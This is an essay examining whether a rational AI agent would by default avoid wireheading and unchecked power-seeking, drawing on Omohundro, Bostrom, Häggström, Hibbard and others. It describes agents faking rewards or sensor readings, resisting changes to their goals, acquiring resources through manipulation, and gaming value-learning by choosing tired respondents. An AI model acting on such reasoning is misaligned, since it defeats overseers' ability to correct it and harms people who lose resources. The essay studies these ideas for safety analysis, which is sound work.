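# Whether a rational agent would avoid self-delusion and unchecked power-seeking by default

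## The claim and the words it depends on

An artificial agent is a computer system that has a goal, keeps some model of its surroundings, and picks the actions it expects to serve the goal best. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how such an agent would behave if it became very good at choosing those actions. They often discuss two possible failures. The agent might tamper with its own evidence of success, so that it registers a goal as achieved when nothing in the world has changed. It could also gather money, computing power and influence without end, leaving everyone else with less. One hopeful reply is that both failures are plainly irrational. Its supporters reason that people who fool themselves or always want more power look irrational to those around them, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would avoid both failures.

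The reply contains two claims, and the arguments for them differ so much that each needs its own name:

- *The no-delusion thesis*: a sufficiently rational agent will not, by default, delude itself about how things stand.
- *The restraint thesis*: a sufficiently rational agent will not, by default, seek power without limit.

A person can consistently accept either claim without the other. Whether either is true depends on what "rational", "delude", "power" and "by default" mean, and each of these terms has more than one meaning in this debate.

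### Three senses of "rational"

*Instrumental rationality* means choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever they are. *Epistemic rationality* means forming beliefs that fit the evidence. *Substantive rationality* means having goals that there is good reason to have, if goals can be assessed that way at all.

A miser might want as many gold coins in her cellar as possible and nothing else. She lends shrewdly, follows the price of gold and keeps honest accounts. She also knows that she will never spend the coins, that hoarding them has lost her every friend she had, and that her nephew will gamble them away within a year of her death. She is epistemically rational because her beliefs fit the evidence, and instrumentally rational because her methods serve her goal very well. Anyone who still wants to call her irrational has to fault the goal itself and argue that coins are not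 worth devoting a life to. That is a charge of substantive irrationality, and philosophers disagree about whether it is ever justified.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom concedes that some philosophers use "rationality" for something "normatively thicker", which an agent with impeccable planning skills might lack. He deliberately sets that sense aside because the instrumental one is more useful for working out what a machine will do, and a machine with indefensible aims can still be very powerful. His definition includes both prediction and planning. The two usually go together, because an agent with bad beliefs tends to pick bad means, except where a false belief would itself be useful.

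Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the choice of sense matters more than Bostrom allowed. They distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence, the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on a goal and give it up. In their view, the standard argument that AI threatens human survival switches between the two. It needs general intelligence to explain how a machine could escape human control, but merely instrumental intelligence to explain why the machine would never reconsider a foolish goal.

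The same complaint applies in reverse to the hopeful reply. A system that plans brilliantly has shown instrumental rationality. Inferring that it would also see that hoarding power is pointless assumes it is rational in the substantive sense too, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

### Expected utility and fixed objectives

Economists and AI researchers usually make instrumental rationality exact with the expected utility rule. Suppose an agent has several options, and each option *a* could lead to various outcomes *o*. Write P(*o* | *a*) for the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the option, and *u*(*o*) for the value the agent places on that outcome. The expected utility of the option is then

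EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome. In words: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. An agent that always chooses this way is an *expected utility maximiser*.

Suppose the miser has 100 coins. She can leave them in the cellar, or lend them all to a merchant who will bring back 120 with probability 0.9 and lose everything with probability 0.1. If her utility is the number of coins she ends up with, keeping them has a utility of 100 and lending them has an expected utility of 0.9 × 120 = 108, so she lends. A second miser wants at least 100 coins and has no use for more. Her utility is 1 for any outcome with 100 coins or more, and 0 for any other. Keeping the coins has a utility of 1 and lending them has an expected utility of 0.9, so she keeps them. Both misers follow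 the rule correctly, and they choose differently only because *u* is different for each.

The rule therefore implies little about an agent's character. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) grants that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption to make about an AI, but treats it as an assumption about what instrumental rationality is. It does not restrict the agent's final goals, since *u* may rank the outcomes in any order.

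People often also assume, without saying so, that *u* never changes. A *fixed objective* is a goal the agent treats as settled and does not expect to correct, though the agent's plans and beliefs can still change with the evidence. Müller and Cannon trace the assumption to the ordinary way of building AI, in which designers give the system an objective that stays the same however skilled the system becomes at reaching it. They also cite the observation that the formal theory does not rule out updating the utility function as one updates beliefs. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed objective is therefore a special case. An agent that regarded its present objective as a first guess at what somebody else wanted would have reasons to accept correction that the miser does not have.

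### What counts as self-delusion

Writers on AI apply the language of delusion to three different things, and an agent could do any of them without doing the others.

Self-delusion means feeding oneself false signals. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats trigger a small current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. They lost all interest in food, water and sleep, and died early. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word *wireheading* to these experiments. An artificial agent wireheads when it takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of achieving that success. The essayist Brian Tomasik describes this as faking reward signals. Less directly, an agent can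 leave the reward mechanism alone and falsify the information that reaches it. Theorists illustrate this with a *delusion box*, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them.

"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the agent need not believe anything false. Yampolskiy's list of human parallels includes counterfeiters and students who break into school computers to change their grades. Such a student wanted the grade and knows he has not learned any chemistry.

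*Self-deception*, by contrast, is holding a belief against the evidence because the belief is convenient. A man who explains away a worrying lump for a year weighs the evidence badly because he dislikes the conclusion it supports, but he doesn't interfere with any signal. Self-deception violates epistemic rationality by definition, so if "rational" means epistemically rational, the no-delusion thesis is trivially true of it. The thesis is an open question only for instrumental rationality: would an agent keep to the evidence even when a comfortable error served its goals better?

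An agent can also swap its goal for an easier one. The best early case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it, in his word, "dead" the next morning. As Yampolskiy recounts, Eurisko had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries, and had then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. This involved no false signal or false belief, because the program really had made no errors, so a goal swap is not strictly a delusion. It belongs in the same family because, as with the rats, the agent records success without achieving the original goal.

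Eurisko also produced an example of the false signal. One of its rules only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. This earned it a very high rating, although it had contributed nothing.

### Power as an end and as a means

*Power* here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, knowledge, computing hardware, legal authority and staying in operation contribute to it. An agent may want power as a final goal or as a means to something else. Most of the AI literature is about power as a means. Its central term is *convergent instrumental goal*, which is something useful for most final goals, so an agent with unknown goals is likely to pursue it.

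An agent can have such a goal without anything like a lust for power. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is useful to people with all sorts of aims because it spares them trouble that would get in the way. Nobody would say the typical taxpayer has an urge to file. An AI might likewise acquire a thousand servers only because they were useful for its other aims.

This removes some of the intuitive support for the restraint thesis. A tyrant who seems irrational has usually come to love power for its own sake, or has wrecked everything else he cared about by pursuing it. An agent that gathers power because power serves its goal, and gives it up when it no longer does, makes neither mistake. If that agent is irrational, the fault must lie in its goal, as the miser's did.

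Power-seeking is "unchecked" when the agent never has enough power and has no regard for those who lose power as a result. These features can occur separately. A prospector who mines unclaimed asteroids forever has only the first, while a burglar who needs exactly one car, and doesn't care whose, has only the second. Showing that some power is useful to nearly everyone doesn't establish either feature. Someone can find coins useful, for example, and still be content with a hundred.

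### Omohundro's paper: one premise, two conclusions

Much of the debate goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a short paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that went online in November 2007 and appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro (2007) argued against the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

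The phrase "by default" in both theses comes from that definition. A tendency holds by default when it appears without designers doing anything specific to produce or prevent it. Designers may still be able to prevent such a tendency, and Omohundro was not predicting unavoidable disaster. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) recommends countering the harmful drives with cooperative goals, laws and enforcement.

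Tarsney uses "default" in a more statistical sense. A default tendency is one that instrumentally rational agents would have under most possible final goals, so an agent with randomly generated goals would more likely than not show it. The two meanings can diverge because engineers do not draw goals at random, and ordinary training might favour unusual goals without anyone intending it. Tarsney adds two premises to get from the statistical tendency to a worry about real systems. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second is that designers will find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that they have given a system the goals they intended.

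Omohundro's starting point was that advanced AI will come to approximate the rational agent of economics, an expected utility maximiser. The argument, given in a March 2008 talk (transcribed in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), begins with wasted resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every leg and never ending up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, any agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility is open to losses of this kind. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove all of them in advance, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources.

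Two conclusions follow, and they pull in opposite directions for anyone hoping to defend both theses.

The agent will protect its measure of success because it judges every possible action, including altering its own workings, by its current utility function. If that function concerns events in the world, the agent will give a low rating to a future in which it fakes its own score, because fewer of those events happen in that future. The paper therefore predicted that almost all systems would guard their utility functions against modification and their "utility measurement systems" against corruption. In the talk, however, Omohundro said that vulnerability to wireheading depends "very critically" on how the utility function is written. For example, a chess machine told to make its internal count of wins as large as possible has every reason to increase the count directly instead of playing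 chess. So even in its original form, the no-delusion thesis applied only to agents whose goals concern the world rather than their own instruments.

A maximiser will also acquire resources, because space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. Nothing in the argument so far gives it a reason to care who goes without. Omohundro's 2013 essay lists ways such an agent could get resources that others hold, ranging from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. One exception is a system whose goal is to switch itself off, which has little use for more hardware, though *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) dismisses such "perverse" goals as irrelevant to most real systems.

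The founding argument thus supports the no-delusion thesis, with a proviso, and counts against the restraint thesis, though how strongly is less clear. As Tarsney points out, power as such plays little explicit part in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's, and mostly later writers grouped resources, survival and the rest under that heading. A reason to want more resources is also weaker than a reason never to stop acquiring them, since getting more may use up more than it brings in.

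The shared premise has critics. Tarsney works with the same model of rationality but is sceptical of arguments that avoidable losses will push every highly optimised agent towards it. This doubt only partly helps someone who wants to keep both theses, because dropping the premise weakens both Omohundro's case that the agent would seek resources and his case that it would refuse to fake its own success. If the premise is kept, a defender of restraint needs more than instrumental rationality to explain why the agent would stop seeking power. The explanation must lie in the content of the agent's goals, the drawbacks of further power for the agent, or some rational standard that goals themselves must meet.

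## Whether reason limits what an agent may want

If there is a rational standard that goals themselves must meet, the restraint thesis has a short argument behind it:

1. A fully rational agent corrects its irrational goals.
2. The ruthless pursuit of power is an irrational goal, or serves one.
3. So a fully rational agent gives up the ruthless pursuit of power.

A parallel argument for the no-delusion thesis would treat "keep my score high, whatever happens in the world" as the irrational goal. Both arguments use "rational" in the substantive sense. Many people probably accept something like the first premise without stating it. Myers and Everett (2026) report in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

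### Whether a goal can be irrational

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that reason has no authority over ends. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he called reason "the slave of the passions". He held that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about what exists or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Hume accepted that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without a failure of reason.

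His two exceptions still allow a good deal of correction. If a ruler invades his neighbours because he wrongly thinks conquest will make him loved, better information might change his mind. It would not change the mind of a ruler who knows he will be hated and wants the land anyway.

Derek Parfit's best-known counterexample, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". In the passage, which Bostrom quotes, the man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, including those he is feeling on a Tuesday, but he never cares about pain that will come on a future Tuesday. Offered agony next Tuesday or a mild headache on Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and Parfit held that his preference is irrational. A follower of Hume could reply that the man plans badly, since on Tuesday he would want to escape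 what he chose on Monday. But this reply explains only part of what is wrong with the choice, because it already seems mad on Monday.

If Parfit is right, his example shows that reason forbids drawing an arbitrary line between things one otherwise treats alike. An agent that wants as much power as it can get, whatever the day, does not draw such a line.

The Kantian argument is more ambitious because it starts from the one rule that Hume's followers seem to accept, which is to take the means to your ends. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that nothing requires us to follow this rule unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. If a man says he wants to get fit but never exercises, calling him irrational assumes that his goal gives him a reason to exercise even when he would rather rest. If his goal is only whatever he desires most at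 the moment, then lying on the sofa shows that he wanted to rest more, and he has broken no rule. Wallace (2001) summarises the next step: choosing an end means accepting a kind of law about which features of one's situation count as reasons, and accepting that law commits a person to the moral law too. On this view, an agent that planned carefully for power and ignored everyone else would violate a principle that its own choices had committed it to.

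In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay argues that "take the means to your ends" is not a real norm, which leaves the argument without a starting point. A real norm must be one that we can reasonably expect agents to follow and that they can also break. He finds that every interpretation of the principle fails one test or the other.

This dispute matters more for judging a machine than for predicting what it will do. Korsgaard's argument concerns agents that choose ends by accepting reasons for them. A chess program finds effective ways to reach checkmate without accepting any reasons, and a far more capable planner might work the same way. A Kantian could refuse to call that planner a rational agent, but that would not stop it from taking people's resources.

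### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom avoided the dispute by framing the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence. He held that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis does not determine its position on another at right angles to it. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The stock example is the *paperclip maximiser*, an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

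The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. An agent does not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to the process that makes its decisions. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

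Hume's psychology would support the thesis, because if beliefs alone never move anyone to act, learning alone can't give an agent a new goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might become extremely intelligent without forming any beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

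*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ease of imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. One can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except evolution, and a few such people exist. We would still expect a superintelligent machine to accept evolution, because it reasons well in general. If there are moral facts, the post argues, the machine would work those out too, just as it would work out mathematical facts. The comparison is good for beliefs, but it extends to goals only if holding a moral belief also motivates the agent to act on it.

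A second post on the forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses writers on AI risk of showing that a clever machine with terrible goals is possible and then reasoning as if it were likely. The distinction matters here because the restraint thesis and the no-delusion thesis are both about what happens by default. Orthogonality refutes the claim that a superintelligence *must* be restrained, but it leaves open what ordinary training tends to produce. Tarsney's version is suitably cautious, claiming only that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal or an intrinsic aversion to power.

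*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. Classical decision theory treats an agent's knowledge and its values as independent variables, and the paper contends that believers in orthogonality have mistaken this modelling assumption for a fact about minds. It argues that evolved intelligence comes with values already in it. That may be a good reason to doubt that a machine would care only about paperclips, but it is a weaker reason to expect restraint, since evolved animals fight over territory and rank.

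### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis only for instrumental intelligence. They argue that risk theorists switch between two kinds of intelligence, and illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imagined, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Risk theorists assume that it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that dominating the world would improve its chances. But they do not expect it to realise that domination might violate people's rights, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think about its off switch could not also question whether to pursue winning at Go.

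Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle. A machine that threatened humanity would need the general's breadth of view, and they see no reason why such a machine could not also reconsider its own goals.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that calling a thought "accessible" can mean either that an agent can consider it or that the agent can accept it. A superintelligence would be able to consider any thought that a human can. Whether it would accept the thought depends on whether the thought is true, and greater intelligence makes false statements, such as "the moon is made of green cheese", harder to accept. "Killing all humans has negative utility"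 is false if utility means games of Go won. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may agree that the sentence is true and still have no reason to care.

This reply seems to me mostly right about the examples.

The off switch affects whether the machine wins and other people's rights do not, so there is a principled distinction between thinking about the switch and thinking about those rights. Even a general who gives up a battle to win the war is using ordinary means-end reasoning.

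People do sometimes revise their deepest aims, and this evidence is harder to explain away. Häggström suggests that they do so because they are unsure what they want, while a paperclip maximiser would know exactly. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, suggests comparing a machine's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen. People do not revise these drives, though hunger strikers override the drive for food. Neither suggestion settles the matter, and Häggström grants that how often an AI reflects on its final goals may depend on its design.

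### Knowing a reason and being moved by it

Suppose a paperclip maximiser understands ethics perfectly. It can predict what people will condemn, write excellent moral philosophy and, if there are objective moral truths, state them all. It can either run a factory peacefully and make a million paperclips, or kill everyone and make a trillion. In the expected utility formula, its ethical knowledge affects only the probabilities P. For example, it knows that people will resist the second plan and which lies would calm them. The values *u* still depend only on the number of paperclips, so it chooses the second plan. Knowing that killing is wrong doesn't motivate it to avoid killing, much as someone who keeps no dietary laws can know which dishes are kosher without wanting to eat only those.

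The machine could also consider adopting a better goal, such as preserving ecosystems. Like Omohundro's agents, it would judge the change by its present goal, and so would usually refuse. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI captures the machine and orders it to make ecosystem preservation its goal. The captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine obeys, and destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine changes its goal for the sake of the paperclips, not for moral reasons.

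*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is no longer failing at anything it is trying to do. If that is correct, a rational paperclip maximiser is free to change its goal, but it still has no reason to adopt a moral one.

Dung concludes that critics of orthogonality often confuse moral ability with moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still have no wish to do it.

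*Moral internalism* might close this gap. In its strong form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Häggström gives the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the three conditions needed to reform the paperclip maximiser: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act accordingly. He admits that if all three hold, his own reasoning about the paperclip maximiser fails, because he had assumed that a stable goal of that kind is possible. He doubts that they all hold but does not rule it out.

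Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. These figures do not show how many hold both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override that motivation.

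Dung's main reply would work even against the strong form. Internalists know that a professor of ethics could have no motivation to act morally. They say that such a professor is not making genuine moral judgements, and is perhaps using "ought" to report what other people call obligatory. They can say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but denying that its judgement was sincere would not prevent the killing. The machine lacks the motivation that a sincere moral judgement requires, and more intelligence would not necessarily supply it.

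By contrast, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also stresses that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that praise and blame depend on this. If a genuine moral agent can break moral laws, an AI that is one could still behave badly.

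The philosopher Peter Railton's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns likelihood. As Dung reports it, Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together. If so, removing one from an artificial system might damage the other. Dung cites a similar observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many scientists who fled Germany were Jewish and in danger, so their opposition is poor evidence that intelligence produces moral insight.

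Against Railton, Dung points to *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to maximize a reward its designers define. It can make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward, however pointless. Some video-game agents, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether arbitrary rewards could also produce the broad, real-world competence of a superintelligence. If they could not, training for that competence would limit which goals a system could end up with.

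### Whether imperfect agents become more rational

So far the argument has concerned agents that are already rational. Real systems are not, but according to the idea of *convergent rationality*, they might become so. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a 2019 post by a machine-learning researcher, sets out this idea and discusses whether systems that grow more intelligent also tend to become more consistent in pursuing goals by whatever means work.

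Its main example is a program trained to label data as accurately as possible. Some of the data are ambiguous, so better predictions alone will never bring its accuracy to 100%. It could reach 100% by altering the test so that every item had the same label. Ordinary programs of this kind do not seem to attempt that, even when they have the opportunity. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that they would attempt it, given enough capacity and enough pressure to improve.

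One argument for such a drift is that an agent able to redesign itself tends to remove its own flaws. A commenter on the post imagines an agent that is perfectly rational except that its programmers made it certain that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to install that certainty, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover unaided that 51 is prime. The successor checks and gets the right answer. Another argument is that the simplest solution to a complicated task may be an internal planner, so training could produce one even though nobody asked for it.

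The post's author nevertheless suspects that the strong version is false. Designers can build agents that look only one step ahead, or that rely on a fixed and faulty model of the world, and such agents may never escape those limitations. The author compares them to someone counting up by 1, who never reaches ω, the first infinite number after all the whole numbers. Small self-improvements might likewise never carry an agent past certain limits, though random changes followed by selection could. A commenter doubts that there is any general pull, and pictures the possible sets of goals and inclinations as a flat plain with dangerous patches, where a drifting system might wander in any direction.

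Even a strong drift toward self-correction would not do what the first premise requires, because it would remove mistaken beliefs and inconsistent plans but leave final goals unchanged. The agent that thinks 51 is prime does not pass on the error, because it does not care whether its successor shares the belief. But a paperclip maximiser does care whether its successor wants paperclips, so it would give its successor that goal.

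Convergent rationality could even count against both theses. According to the post, it would make rule-based ethics unstable, so a system that avoided seizing power only because of a rule might reason its way past the rule. And the labelling program that became "more rational" would do so by faking its test.

### Whether wanting power is irrational

The second premise also has problems. Few people would call curing disease an irrational goal, but a machine devoted to it might find that the fastest way to succeed is to take over laboratories, hospitals and national budgets. That plan is wrong because it disregards everyone else. To call it irrational, one has to show that reason requires regard for others, as Korsgaard believes, and Parfit's example about Tuesdays doesn't support that claim.

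An agent with correct moral beliefs might even have reason to take everything. Häggström recalls Bostrom's scenario in which hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is objectively true. A superintelligence that understood this and acted on it would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement of matter for producing pleasure, so people would not survive. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humanity and converting the rest. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best ethical outcome, though they do not advocate it. An agent with the right goals would therefore leave other people with power only if those goals give enough weight to their interests or rights.

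Peli Grietzer's account of rationality in *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, is more favourable to the premise. Grietzer argues that rational people take part in practices such as mathematics or friendship rather than aiming at final goals, and that they promote a practice by doing it well. A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person spreads kindness by being kind. Seizing the planet to get more computing power for mathematical research would plausibly fall outside the practice of mathematics, so an agent guided by that practice would not regard it as a success. Grietzer concedes that the boundaries of a practice are a delicate matter, and that an AI supporting one group's practice might harm other people. Grietzer also allows that maximisers may be just as natural a type of agent, so a system's intelligence alone would not determine which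 type it became.

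## Why an agent with goals about the world would refuse to fool itself

The no-delusion thesis can do without a rational standard for goals. Its defenders have an argument that uses only instrumental rationality, so it applies to a paperclip maximiser as much as to a saint:

1. A rational agent compares its options, including changes to itself, by the goals it has now.
2. Its goals concern events in the world, not its own record of those events.
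3. It can foresee that a false signal would not bring those events about, and that producing the signal would waste time or leave it acting blind.
4. So it rates the false signal below honest work, and declines.

### Judging a change by present goals

The usual illustration is Omohundro's chess machine, in the version where its utility is the number of games it will win. The machine keeps a counter of its wins in memory and could raise it at any time without playing. Before acting, it uses its model of the world, which includes a model of itself, to predict what would happen if it changed itself to raise the counter directly. It predicts that the changed machine would spend its time doing so and win no more games. Suppose the machine would win 1,000 games if it left itself alone. The changed machine would win none, even if its counter reached a billion. The original machine judges both futures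 by the number of games won, so it values them at 1,000 and 0 and leaves the counter alone.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about changes of goal. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone killed and expects that taking the pill would lead to deaths, even though he might be very satisfied with the results once he had swallowed it. Yudkowsky concluded, in what he called a folk theorem, that rational agents in ordinary circumstances change themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions. *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser.

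Omohundro's 2008 talk describes three exceptions, in which an agent could have reason to change its own utility function. An agent with the odd goal of maximising the time during which its stored utility function equals zero should rewrite that function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent facing a hostile rival might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm the agent itself, and let the rival see it, because a credible threat deters attack. Omohundro credits this last case to the researcher Carl Shulman. In each case, the agent still judges the change by its present goal and finds that it serves that goal.

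*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has several goals, staying in operation may serve one of them without serving the whole set. Likewise, keeping a goal may serve that goal without serving the whole set. For example, a man who wants both to write a novel and to stay married may be wise to give up the novel, even though he is then much less likely to write it.

### Tampered sensors

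The chess machine distinguishes its counter from the games because its utility function is about games. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Daniel Dewey (2011) considers an agent that knows the world only through its observations, and so might seem more prone to fooling itself. Its utility function evaluates its entire interaction history, meaning everything it has done and observed. The agent has no motive to rewrite that function or falsify its memories, for the same reason that Gandhi has no motive to take the pill. Falsifying its sensor readings is a trickier case because those readings are part of the history that the function evaluates.

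Dewey answers that the history also includes the tampering. Suppose a cleaning robot tapes a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. Its history then contains the act of taping, followed by a long run of tidy images. A properly designed utility function accounts for how reliable the sensors are, so it gives those images no weight as evidence about the room. The robot can work this out in advance, so it expects a low score from taping up the photograph.

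The argument depends heavily on the utility function being "properly designed". A function based only on the images would give the robot the maximum score. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports that Dewey expected reinforcement learners to alter their surroundings to get reward, whether or not they did what their designers wanted.

### Scoring the model instead of the inputs

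Hibbard's paper offers a way to design such a function, in response to an argument that several standard kinds of agent would choose to use a delusion box. Hibbard noticed that people often judge how things are going without looking. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, so he concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the state of the dogs in his mental model of the house. When he watched a film, the images changed his ideas about a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs.

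A *model-based utility function* copies this in two steps. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations, *h*, to find the model *q* that best explains them, with a preference for shorter models. It then scores the states of affairs in the model:

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*).

Here *z* is one possible history of the things the model describes, including things the agent cannot see. The agent scores each history and weights the score by how probable that history is, given what the agent has done and observed.

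One of Hibbard's examples is easier to follow if a lamp replaces his true-or-false variable. The lamp is in another room. Every fourth minute, a coin toss decides whether it is on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. Each minute, the agent guesses whether the lamp will be on or off a minute later. The agent sees the lamp through a camera, but it can replace the camera's picture with any other.

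If the agent watches honestly, it guesses correctly in three minutes out of four and has an even chance in the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 points a minute. If it always replaces the picture, it soon loses track of the lamp and guesses correctly half the time. But it can make the fake picture agree with every guess. Whether faking pays therefore depends on whether the agent earns its points by matching the picture or by matching the lamp in its model:

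| | Points for matching the picture | Points for matching the modelled lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the lamp | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Replace the picture | 1 | 0.5 |

Hibbard calculated the figures for the modelled lamp, and the others follow from the same set-up. The agent can learn without being told that the lamp and the picture are different things. During a training period, it can replace the picture for a minute and then stop. The old picture usually comes back, so something other than the picture must have kept the lamp's state in the meantime, and the simplest model that explains this contains a lamp.

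The agent in this example values sight only because sight improves its guesses. It could fake what it sees for three minutes out of every four and lose nothing, provided it looked just after each coin toss. Hibbard similarly argues that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world, it places no extra value on continuing to observe. So the argument gives an agent a reason to observe accurately when it needs the information, but not to value truth for its own sake.

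Hibbard also proved that such an agent would not replace its utility function with one that made self-delusion attractive. A replacement policy that did strictly better by the agent's present utility function would have to choose better than the agent after at least one possible observation. But the agent already picks the best available option by that function after every observation, so no such replacement exists.

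The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or rewrite the agent's program, that the agent changes its policy only for a definite gain, and that it discounts the future at a constant rate. Many people do not discount this way. They would rather have 100 coins today than 110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both dates were a month away. An agent with preferences like that has a reason to interfere with its later self.

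The proof that an agent would preserve its goals does not require its utility function to be model-based. An agent that cares only about seeing high numbers would protect that goal as firmly as an agent with goals about the world would protect its own. Goal preservation therefore can't establish by itself that an agent would avoid self-delusion, because it applies to bad goals as well as good ones.

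### Reward as evidence about value

Someone still has to write the utility function, which is difficult when the goal is as vague as making people happy, and more difficult when the agent's model of the world is a neural network that its designers cannot read. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the designers only have to give a reward when they like the result, but it produces an agent that wants the reward. To combine the advantages of both approaches, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that uses the reward as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function and tries to maximize that function.

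Suppose the agent is learning chess and doesn't yet know which positions count as wins. A judge looks at the board and sends a reward through a sensor that the agent can alter. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the true reward function gives −1 for a certain final position, which is in fact a loss, and a 1/3 chance that it gives +1. Both candidate functions give 0 for a neutral position. The agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to read +1. If it then took the reading at face value, it would become certain that losing is good, because only one of its two hypotheses allows a reward of +1 there. It would therefore value the loss at 1, more than the 0 it could get from the neutral position.

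Treating reward as evidence is therefore not enough. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, their agent ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could use a related trick, choosing whom to ask or waiting until they were tired.

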